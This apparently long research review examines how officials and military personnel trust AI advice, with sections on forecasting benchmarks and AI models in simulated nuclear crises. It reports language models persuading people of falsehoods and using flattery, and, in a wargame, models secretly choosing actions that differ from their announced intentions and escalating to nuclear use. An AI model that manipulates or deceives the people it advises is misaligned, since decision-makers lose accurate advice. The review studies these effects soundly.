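Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in language models and then lose trust rather than gain it. In their fourth experiment, the model persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it on the first question, before it had any record. However, the model that had always been right persuaded 67% with feedback and only 38% without it. Confirmed successes seem to add trust, at least when people are sure of their own answer.

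Participants without feedback noticed some of the errors. In the first four discussions of the third experiment, the model persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. But rejecting a false claim did not make participants warier of the advisor on the next question. An official might likewise notice an AI system's mistake about a familiar country and still trust what it says about an unfamiliar one.

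The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with other participants acting as advisors. All 263 decision-makers received feedback. Across all the discussions, they ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65% of the time. On the final question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of decision-makers when all its earlier answers had been right and 55% when only half had been, while the human advisors persuaded 51% and 45%. Errors therefore reduced GPT-5's persuasiveness more than the humans', as Dietvorst and colleagues found, but GPT-5 never became less persuasive than the humans. The human advisors were weak competition, though, because they had no special knowledge and often had to defend an answer they had rejected themselves.

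Arguing for the truth gave advisors only a weak advantage. In the pooled experiments, true and false answers were about equally persuasive to participants who were 50% confident in their own answer. Among those who were 90% confident, the model did about 17 percentage points better when it argued for the truth. People who are unsure of their answer, and so need advice most, are therefore the least protected against bad advice.

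Flattery may have influenced participants more than it should have. Of the strategies the researchers coded in the models' opening messages, only flattery predicted persuasion, with odds about 2.5 times as high when a model used it. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

These were also quiz questions with clear answers, and participants earned nothing extra for getting them right. The first three experiments used students at one US university, and the fourth used adults recruited online. Each participant had five short conversations in one session with models instructed to persuade them. Officials have more at stake and more time to check the advice. They may also know more, but participants who rated themselves more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade.

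### Outcomes that decision-makers never see

Jones and colleagues could switch feedback on or off, but in practice the decision often determines whether feedback arrives. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives the example of a bank, which finds out whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it makes the loan.

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show how missing feedback can distort trust. In the model, a decision-maker repeatedly hears from a machine and then chooses whether to act, for example whether to order a biopsy. They find out whether the machine was right only if they act, and otherwise leave their opinion of it unchanged. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias.

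Suppose an official enforces an arms embargo by choosing which ships to search, and 10 of every 100 ships carry weapons. A machine flags suspicious ships, but the official doesn't know whether the machine is good or poor.

| | Good machine | Poor machine |
|---|---|---|
| Flags among the 10 ships with weapons | 9 | 6 |
| Flags among the 90 clean ships | 9 | 36 |

Suppose the machine is good, and the official searches every ship it flags. Nine searches find weapons and nine find nothing. A good machine is 1.5 times as likely as a poor one to flag a ship with weapons, so each find multiplies the odds that the machine is good by 1.5. A good machine is a quarter as likely to flag a clean ship, so each false alarm divides those odds by four. After nine of each, the official's trust collapses. The best evidence for the machine is that it correctly let 81 clean ships pass, when a poor machine would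 have passed 54, but the official never searches those ships.

As trust falls, the official relies on their own judgement again and searches some ships that the machine had cleared. Most carry no weapons, so trust recovers and the cycle starts again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that if cases that call for action are rare enough, the decision-maker's belief in a better machine never settles. With these numbers, and an official whose accuracy lies between the two machines', that happens when fewer than about 28 ships in 100 carry weapons.

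The opposite error is possible when cases that call for action are common. If more than about 70 ships in 100 carried weapons, the official could become certain that a poor machine was good, because most searches would find weapons and the official would never see the weapons on ships that went unsearched.

An official who repeatedly overrules a good machine may therefore have no bias against machines. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023) makes the same point about this research. The result comes from a model, not from observing real officials, and a careful official could partly avoid this mistake. Anyone who knew roughly how many ships carry weapons could judge the machine by counting the ships it flags, because a poor machine would flag 42 of every 100 and a good one only 18.

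Past records do not easily solve the problem either. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that the person who made each decision may have known things that the records leave out. The ships that officials chose to search may therefore differ from the others in ways that later analysts cannot see.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

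Unlike in the embargo example, where acting reveals the truth, a government that acts to prevent an event can't tell whether the warning was right. Suppose an AI system warns that a neighbour will attack within a month, the government sends troops to the border, and no attack comes. The warning may have been right and the troops may have deterred the attack, or the neighbour may never have planned one.

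Bayes' rule shows how little the official should learn from the quiet month. As before, the official starts out 75% sure that the system is good. Suppose that, without the troops, an attack would follow 80% of a good system's warnings and 50% of a coin-flipper's, and that sending troops prevents 90% of attacks. The chance of a quiet month is then

- good system: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92
- coin-flipper: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95

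These are nearly the same, so the belief should fall only from 75% to about 74%. An official who counts the quiet month as a false alarm would lower it to 55%. After several successful warnings, that official would have almost no trust left in the system, even though it may have prevented several wars.

The system could also get too much credit. If every quiet month counted as a success, a system that constantly warned of attacks would never be marked wrong as long as the government kept responding. The official should therefore look for evidence that the response could not have affected. For instance, the system might predict that the neighbour has already moved fuel and field hospitals to the border, which the government could check before sending troops.

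### Keeping score when feedback takes years

Since foreign ministries may wait years for feedback, officials' trust in an AI system is likely to depend on first impressions, how persuasive its arguments are and a few memorable failures. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that persuasive but unreliable systems could stay influential for a long time, while a good system could lose its influence after one public mistake.

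A ministry could get faster feedback by asking the system for probabilities on questions that resolve within weeks, such as whether a ceasefire will last until the end of the month or a parliament will ratify a treaty. One common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and always answering 50% earns 0.25.

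An official needs more forecasts to tell a good system from a slightly worse one than from one that guesses at random. Going from 75% to 99% sure that a system is right 80% of the time, rather than guessing at random, would take about 18 yes-or-no forecasts on average. If the alternative were a system that is right 70% of the time, it would take about 136. A ministry that waited for coups would need generations to collect 136 results, but at ten questions a week it would need about three months.

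The ministry should choose the questions in advance and count every forecast, including those that nobody acted on. The ambassador and desk officers should answer the same questions, so that officials can compare their scores with the system's. Leaving out events that the ministry's own response might change would help. For decisions like the ship searches, the ministry could also check a few randomly chosen cases that the machine had cleared, which would reduce verification bias.

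Testing the system on past crises would be quicker still, but a language model may have learned the outcomes in training. New questions avoid this problem, and forecasting researchers already use them to score language models.

A good score on short-term questions is still only indirect evidence about advice on a ten-year alliance. Few people have long records on such questions either, so the ambassador's advice has much the same weakness. Officials also may not act on the scores, since many of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants rejected the model after seeing it outperform a human forecaster. But those participants saw the forecasts one at a time, and a summary of both forecasters' average errors might persuade more people. The ministry should also keep separate scores for different kinds of question, so that officials don't trust a system on troop movements because of its excellent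 record on elections.

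## How officers, officials and crisis managers use machine advice

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online workers. Researchers have also tested cadets, soldiers, senior officers and civil servants, whose work is closer to that of a foreign minister or crisis manager. But nearly all of these studies use imaginary cases, and some of their headline figures are easy to misread.

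### Knowing a little about AI

The largest of these projects began with the general public. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants completed ten harder rounds, in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had only 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

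In most of these rounds, a supposed team member then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right, whether the team member was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether it had already undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn expected trust in AI to rise and then fall as people's knowledge of it increases. People who know nothing about a technology may avoid it, people who know a little may overrate their understanding of it (the Dunning–Kruger effect), and people who know a lot should be more aware of its limits. The researchers scored each participant's background in AI using a short quiz and questions about their familiarity and experience with it. After AI advice, participants with the lowest scores changed their answer in an estimated 20% of rounds.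 The rate peaked at 25% for those with intermediate scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest.

This curve shows how readily people change their answers, which is not the same as automation bias, because a change to the right answer counts as much as a change to the wrong one. It also includes rounds in which the advice simply agreed with the participant. If a participant's first answer is right with probability p, and the advice is right half the time at random, the chance that they disagree is

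p × 0.5 + (1 − p) × 0.5 = 0.5.

The advice therefore contradicted the first answer in about half of the rounds, regardless of the participant's skill. If people switched answers only when contradicted, they did so in about 40% of disagreements at the bottom of the scale, 50% at the peak and 32% at the top.

It is hard to say how often participants should have deferred to an algorithm. They had good reason to trust one that had undergone extensive testing, but in the experiment even that algorithm was right only about half the time, so following it was no better than tossing a coin.

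A supplementary analysis of participants who had done badly during practice comes closer to measuring appropriate reliance. When these participants switched to the algorithm's answer, the share of switches that led to the right answer rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. Knowledge of AI may help people tell good advice from bad, as well as making them more cautious. The figure for people with the most AI background rests on relatively few participants, though, since three quarters scored below about 0.31 on the 0-to-1 scale.

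Participants who did well in practice were harder for the AI to persuade. Those with a perfect practice score changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice round wrong. But a human analyst with extensive training persuaded people about 24% of the time, whatever their practice score. If officials behave similarly, a confident ambassador might discount advice from an AI system more than advice from a well-regarded colleague, and a minister who uses a chatbot to draft speeches but knows little about how it works might be near the peak of the curve.

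### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The main comparison uses only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a visual guide.

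| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Total rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| "Rejected" right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

All four percentages appear to use the total number of rounds as the denominator, although the AI was wrong in only about half of them. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, cadets followed wrong advice in an estimated 8.3% of the rounds where it was given, and civilians in 18.2%. Cadets were still less than half as likely as civilians to be misled, but both groups were misled about twice as often as the headline figures suggest.

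The figures for rejecting right advice are more misleading. Cadets should have received right advice in about 258 rounds, so 229 rejections would mean that they rejected it 89% of the time. The rate is probably this high because the count includes rounds in which the cadet's first answer was already right and the AI agreed. Cadets who kept their answer in those rounds were following the advice but would have been counted as rejecting it.

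We can make a rough correction by assuming that first answers were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, when cadets got 77% right and civilians 52%. About 199 of the cadets' 258 first answers would then already have been right, leaving 59 disagreements, of which about 30, or roughly half, would be real rejections. The same calculation for civilians gives about 304 rejections in 382 disagreements, or 80%. So although the headline rates are nearly identical, there might be a large difference in the cadets' favour. This is only an estimate, and it would change considerably if the civilians were more accurate in these rounds than in practice.

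Even people who really reject a machine's advice may not distrust machines. The cadets were much better at the task in practice, so they had more reason to trust their own judgment. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

The two groups also differ in other ways, which makes it hard to attribute their different results to military training. The civilians took part in 2022 and came from nine countries, while the cadets took part three years later, when chatbots were much more common. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, but people's willingness to believe an AI might have changed. The cadets were also mostly men (72%, compared with 43% of the civilians), and fewer than half of the cadets invited completed the survey.

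The cadets knew more about AI, which would put them further along Horowitz and Kahn's curve. But neither background in AI nor trust in it predicted who followed wrong advice once the analysis accounted for whether someone was at West Point. Something else, such as practice in making decisions under pressure, may have protected the cadets.

Cadets paid more attention to how well tested the source was than to whether it was a machine. They switched answers in 8.5% of rounds when the source had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. They switched at almost the same rate for AI advice (6.5%) as for human advice (6.1%). Among the civilians, neither the level of testing nor the type of source made a statistically significant difference.

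Giving more weight to a well-tested source is sensible, but in this experiment the description of the testing was unrelated to how often the source was right, and the cadets could not have known this. An official who responds the same way could be misled by a supplier's claims about testing, so a ministry would need to check those claims against its own records of the system's forecasts.

### Strike decisions by Israeli personnel

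Military personnel did distinguish between humans and machines in a more realistic setting. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of an AI system that recommends targets. Shereshevsky, who conducted the research with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed.

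This counts as algorithm aversion, but it does not show who made better decisions. If the evidence for a strike was weak, participants who hesitated over the machine's recommendation may have judged it correctly, and those who trusted the human officers may have approved too quickly.

Shereshevsky also reports no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. A lower approval rate for the machine's recommendations can't rule out automation bias, because people may approve too many bad recommendations from both sources.

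The result seems to conflict with press reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that searches for suspected combatants. Many operators in Gaza reportedly approved Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds, according to a passage from *Black Box Warfare* quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide are probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders required before a strike.

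This disagreement affects how we explain over-reliance. An operator who approves a target in 20 seconds may trust the machine too much, or may be following orders from a commander who wants many strikes and accepts many errors. Training the operator to be more sceptical would help in the first case but might change little in the second.

Aversion also does little to limit a machine's influence if the machine produces enough recommendations. Shereshevsky gives the example of human analysts who identify 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day. An officer who rejected nine out of ten of the system's targets would still approve about 1,800 in a year, 18 times the analysts' total. An AI system that sends a foreign ministry hundreds of warnings could likewise determine what officials spend their time on, even if they rarely accept its conclusions.

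### Misread data and automatic settings

Two military accidents show how both kinds of error can happen outside experiments. In July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite this as an example of harm from algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected its identification.

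The US Navy's own investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Aegis therefore supplied measurements consistent with an airliner, but the crew had to decide what the aircraft was. Crew members reported that it was descending, and one linked it to a code that suggested an Iranian fighter. The investigators thought that stress and expectations may have led some of the crew to distort the data unconsciously.

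The crew failed to use accurate data from a machine, but this is weak evidence that they distrusted the machine. Some of them apparently believed they were reporting what it showed. A minister who ignores an AI system's forecast may likewise have misread or misheard it, perhaps because an adviser summarised it wrongly. Explaining why the system is reliable wouldn't correct that mistake.

The opposite error, relying too much on the machine, contributed to two accidents in 2003, when US Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft and killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to faults in the system's automated tracking and its method of recognising friendly aircraft, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The crews' reliance on the machine was therefore partly a decision their organisation had made long beforehand.

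### What senior officers say they would trust

Cadets and missile crews rank far below the people who advise presidents. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed higher-ranking officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were aged 36 to 55, and the US military draws its future generals and admirals from officers like these.

Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, a survey method that randomly varies several details in a description and estimates how much each one affects people's answers. The officers imagined a large war in which the US Army had adopted a new AI technology. Each description gave nine details, such as the technology's purpose, its precision and how many civilians had died from its use. The officers then rated their trust in the technology on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a 0-to-1 scale.

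| Feature of the AI technology | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest precision | 0.70 |
| Lowest precision in the survey | 0.59 |
| Humans and AI share control | 0.68 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |
| US regulation | 0.66 |
| Most civilian deaths | 0.47 |

One step on the original five-point scale equals 0.25, so the differences for precision and autonomy are less than half a step. Civilian deaths mattered much more, with the highest number reducing trust by 0.31, or more than a full step, compared with the lowest. Officers' trust depended little on whether the technology operated on land, in the air or in space, or on whether China or Russia had also adopted it.

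Officers trusted technology under US regulation just as much as under international oversight, although Lushenko emphasises the latter. A more cautious reading is that officers want somebody to regulate these systems. Regulation might reassure them about quality or give them some protection from blame if things go wrong, but these ratings cannot show which matters more.

The officers were judging a battlefield technology, although Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions. They had no estimate of their own to revise and received no recommendation to accept or reject. They also already knew how many civilians had died when they gave their rating, whereas a commander has to decide whether to trust a system before seeing what happens.

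In a written comment, one officer said, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but added that AI would be a big part of the future. Taken literally, the first statement is algorithm aversion, since no amount of evidence would be enough for full trust. It could also express a reasonable wish to keep checking AI's advice, because a system with an excellent record can still fail in a new kind of war.

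### One more voice in the meeting

Groups usually make senior decisions, and their members may disagree about how much an AI system's advice is worth. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) describe an exercise they ran at the Carnegie Endowment, a US foreign policy research institute. They asked technology and regional experts to work through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. At one point, they offered the experts a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military options and explain their likely consequences.

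The experts immediately wanted to know more about the system and why it made its recommendations. They also wanted to compare its advice with the views of the human experts around the table. The AI became one more source of advice that the decision-makers needed reason to trust. Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that AI could slow decisions down, rather than speed them up as people often expect, because officials would need time to check its advice and combine it with everything else they knew.

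The exercise also raised the opposite concern. One participant compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, there. If officials think the system is all-knowing, an intelligence analyst may be reluctant to contradict it. The group could then settle on the AI's view too quickly, especially when time is short.

Who owns an AI system might also affect the system's influence. Chivvis and Kavanagh suggest that the agency that develops the best AI could gain power over the others, and they expect the US Defense Department to have an advantage because of its funding. Diplomats might discount advice from the department's system because they see it as the department's position. In a survey, this would look like algorithm aversion, although the diplomats would be reacting to a rival agency.

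This was a discussion among experts about an imaginary assistant, so it can suggest how a crisis meeting might go but can't show how often groups would resist or defer to AI. Still, the experts asked for the system's reasons and background before accepting its options, much as officials might with an unfamiliar human adviser.

Officials can only ask such questions if they know AI is involved. Erskine and Miller (2026) point out in *Computer says, "war"* that AI already contributes indirectly to decisions about going to war, because intelligence agencies use it to collect and analyse information. A minister might read an ambassador's assessment without knowing that an AI system had selected the reports behind it. A minister who distrusts AI would then have no reason to be more cautious than usual, and could rely on AI while believing they had rejected it.

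### Civil servants and selective adherence

People's response to advice can also depend on whether it confirms what they already believe. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use "selective adherence" to mean adopting algorithmic advice when it matches one's stereotypes. An inspector might follow a fraud warning about a member of a distrusted minority, for example, but question the same warning about someone else.

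Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first two, with 605 and 904 participants, people followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than an equivalent prediction from a human expert. The second experiment also tested selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, and whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference.

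The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities, relying partly on an algorithm with discriminatory results, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination and biased algorithms. If so, this alertness may fade with time or be absent in countries without such a scandal. Civil servants may also differ from the public for other reasons, such as training in equal treatment.

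In emergencies, too, officials may prefer advice that matches their beliefs. In an experiment, 322 Chinese emergency officials were much more receptive to AI recommendations when the reasoning was similar to their own. This preference may be reasonable, since experienced officials often reason well and agreement with them can be a sign of good advice. The risk is greatest when officials are wrong, because they may then discount the warnings they most need. For example, a minister who is convinced that a rebel army is weak may welcome a forecast that the capital will hold and look for faults in a forecast that it will fall.

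### Leaders who consult chatbots

Several politicians have acknowledged using AI, including South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung. In October 2026, he published an answer from Gemini, Google's AI model, during a dispute over whether the heads of two investigative agencies should attend Cabinet meetings. The answer supported their attendance. Yi (2026), in *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*, reports that opposition politicians responded with Gemini answers that they said supported their concerns about the agencies' independence.

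Lee's office said he had used Gemini to check legal facts, not to decide how to govern. According to Park (2026), in the *Segye Ilbo* article *靑 "대통령, AI에 국정 기대는 것 아냐"*, the office added that Lee had believed the argument before he used AI and had stated it publicly at a Cabinet meeting on 13 October.

If that account is accurate, Lee used the AI's answer to support a position he already held, so the episode is not a case of a leader taking advice from AI. His opponents used their answers in the same way. The weight of advice can't be calculated when the advice matches the first opinion, because the formula would divide by zero. Such use might still affect policy, since a leader who receives a confident answer in their favour may become less willing to compromise.

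In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, the AI ethics researcher Bryson (2026) answers a journalist's questions about the episode. Bryson argues that leaders should always say where their knowledge comes from so that other people can check it. A chatbot makes this harder because the source it cites may not be the basis for its answer, so somebody has to read the source and see whether it supports the claim. Lee's post at least made such a check possible, whereas a leader who consulted a chatbot privately and repeated its argument would have hidden where the argument came from.

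Bryson also recommends asking several independent models, preferably from different countries, when an answer is hard to find. This should help if the models make different mistakes, but not if they were trained on the same faulty articles.

US politicians have given less detail. Han (2026), in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, reports that President Trump said he used AI but didn't want to explain how. Senator Tommy Tuberville told The Washington Post that he consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about subjects such as the public health insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid. AI may have more influence when someone uses it to learn about an unfamiliar subject than when Lee uses Gemini, because someone without an opinion has nothing to compare the answer with.

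Armed forces use AI on a much larger scale. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that US Central Command made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which combines and analyses military data, in the war against Iran. The system reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Erskine and Miller describe agreements in late 2024 that made Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI models available for US defence and national security work.

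These accounts show that leaders and commanders have access to AI and sometimes use it, but not what they would have decided without it. A commander who approves a target from Maven might have chosen the same target from a human analyst's list. Recording the commander's decision before showing the machine's advice, as the experiments do, would reveal whether the advice changed it, but would lose some of the speed that makes the system attractive.

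### Testing officials in realistic conditions

None of these studies followed a serving minister, ambassador or head of government through a real crisis. The professionals in the experiments couldn't question a language model at length, although conversation made a large difference to persuasion among students. The experiments also didn't follow the same officials over months of successes and failures with one system.

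The West Point experiment could not show whether cadets would fail to act because a machine raised no alarm, since participants who received no recommendation had no chance to change their answer. A crisis exercise could test this by leaving an important event out of the system's alerts but including it in the ordinary reports. If watch officers with the system missed the event more often than those without the system, the missing alert would be a likely cause.

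Exercises could also show how advice moves through a ministry. Researchers could ask the desk officer, the ambassador and the minister for separate probabilities before the AI's forecast arrives, and again after each stage of discussion. This would reveal whether the minister rejected the forecast or only received a weakened version of it. Kahn and colleagues likewise suggest experiments with teams, and with mid- and late-career officers.

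Measuring reliance in a real crisis would be harder. A ministry could record officials' estimates before and after they see the AI's advice, but those records might later become evidence in a parliamentary inquiry. A minister who knew this might follow the AI to avoid blame, or refuse to give a first estimate. Keeping the records confidential for some years would reduce that pressure, but it would delay any public check on whether the minister had been right to overrule the AI.

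## How good AI advice is in diplomacy and international crises

Whether a minister is right to overrule an AI system depends partly on how good its advice is, and the same advice can be good in one respect and poor in another. In the embassy case, the system forecasts that the city will probably fall within a month, indicates how sure it is by giving 70% rather than 95%, and recommends leaving now. By late 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as well as leading human forecasters on short-term questions. The evidence about their recommendations is much weaker and gives several reasons for caution.

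### Forecasts compared with those of experts

The fairest tests use questions about events that haven't happened yet. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs one called FutureEval, in which a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems ("bots") answer the same questions. Wilson (2026) gives the scores so far in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

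| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was so small that it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). This doesn't prove that the teams are equally good, and four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot. The result applies only to the strongest bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so a ministry that picked an AI forecaster carelessly could do much worse.

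The Forecasting Research Institute runs another test, ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events.

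Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and have not competed since. The institute has to adjust for differences between the questions they answered and newer ones, and it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The superforecasters' score on market questions also rests on only 57 resolved questions, according to *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's data. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its criticism is sound. The criticism doesn't apply to FutureEval, where the professionals answered current questions and still had almost no lead.

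Neither test's headline score covers geopolitics alone. ForecastBench takes some questions from a database of armed conflicts, but Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports a concern that many others involve weather, sports or finance, where access to data may matter more than judgement. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) gives an opinion on social and political questions in particular. De Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on these questions, but by August 2026 thought they were close. At that time, bots held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament, including first. However, De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, and luck strongly affects rankings in a single tournament.

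An official who opens a chatbot may not get forecasts this good. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research and other studies, cites a live test in which removing search made a forecasting system's Brier score 3.6 times as high. At that rate, a good score of 0.10 would become 0.36, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. A ministry that keeps its AI on a secure network without current news could have this problem.

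A system also doesn't need to match superforecasters to be useful to most ministries. Leading language models had overtaken the median member of the public by October 2025. Ambassadors and desk officers rarely publish forecasts that anyone can score, so we don't know where they would rank. If an official is no more accurate than a leading system on short-term questions, and the two make different mistakes, the system's forecast deserves a weight of at least 0.5. In most of the judge-advisor experiments, people gave advice much less weight than that. Even a fairly old model can help. *AI forecasting in 2026* also cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved accuracy by 24–28%.

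### How sure a forecast should be

A forecaster can expect the right things and still be too sure of them. The Brier score penalises this. Suppose two systems predict whether each of ten ceasefires will last a month, and eight of them do. One system gave every ceasefire an 80% chance and the other gave every one 95%. Their scores are

- 80% forecasts: 0.8 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.16
- 95% forecasts: 0.8 × (0.95 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.95 − 0)² ≈ 0.18

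Both systems expected all ten ceasefires to last, so counting right and wrong answers would rate them equally. The first scores better because it is well calibrated, meaning its 80% claims come true 80% of the time. It is still not very informative. A system that could tell which two ceasefires would fail would score close to 0.

AI forecasters have had trouble with calibration. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a statistical correction to bots' stated probabilities lowered their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. A constant gap of about 13 percentage points between stated probabilities and true frequencies would raise the score by about that much, since 0.13² ≈ 0.017. The review also found that among the winners of a tournament in autumn 2025, those who stopped their bots from giving extreme probabilities tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.48). A bot that misreads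 a question or relies on old news can lose more from one wrong 99% forecast than it gains from many correct ones.

These figures come from older bots, and newer bots may be better calibrated. The correction is also easier to apply to a machine than to an ambassador, because software can adjust every forecast in the same way. But it depends on a record of similar questions, so a correction based on elections and share prices might not improve a system's forecasts about a siege.

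### Recommendations in simulated nuclear crises

Forecasting tournaments can't score a recommendation such as "leave now", because it can't turn out to be true or false. Researchers instead put models in simulated crises and study what they choose.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action that didn't have to match it. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

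| Highest level reached, as a share of each model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Payne reports that tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, were used in 95% of games. That figure may be too high. The study's scale ranks threatening a strategic strike, which targets an enemy's homeland, above actual tactical use, so a model that made such a threat without firing anything would count as having passed the tactical level.

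All-out war was rare, occurring only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's action with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

GPT-5.2 seemed to escalate much further when it faced a deadline. On a scale where all-out war is 1,000, its median peak escalation was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. The games with deadlines also used different crises, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, a minister who stresses that time is running out might get a more aggressive recommendation than one who describes the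 same crisis calmly.

These games are only indirect evidence about advice. The models played leaders who wanted to win, and some instructions encouraged boldness with a warning that an opportunity might not come again. An advisor could recommend waiting, ask for more information or explain the disadvantages of a concession. No people played the same games, so the results can't show whether human players would have been more restrained. But Payne cites an earlier study of a US–China crisis by Lamparth and colleagues, who found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts.

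Models may be more useful for suggesting options than for choosing between them. In a Taiwan wargame described in George Mason University's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), an AI advisor suggested a wide range of responses, including some that the human decision-makers would have adopted if they had thought of them. The advisor also ignored some questions, although newer models may do this less often.

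### Different countries, different answers

A model's recommendation can depend on which country it is advising. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, tested this in an early benchmark with 400 scenarios. Its *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* reports that some models were much more likely to recommend escalation than others, and that all of them were more likely to recommend it to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China.

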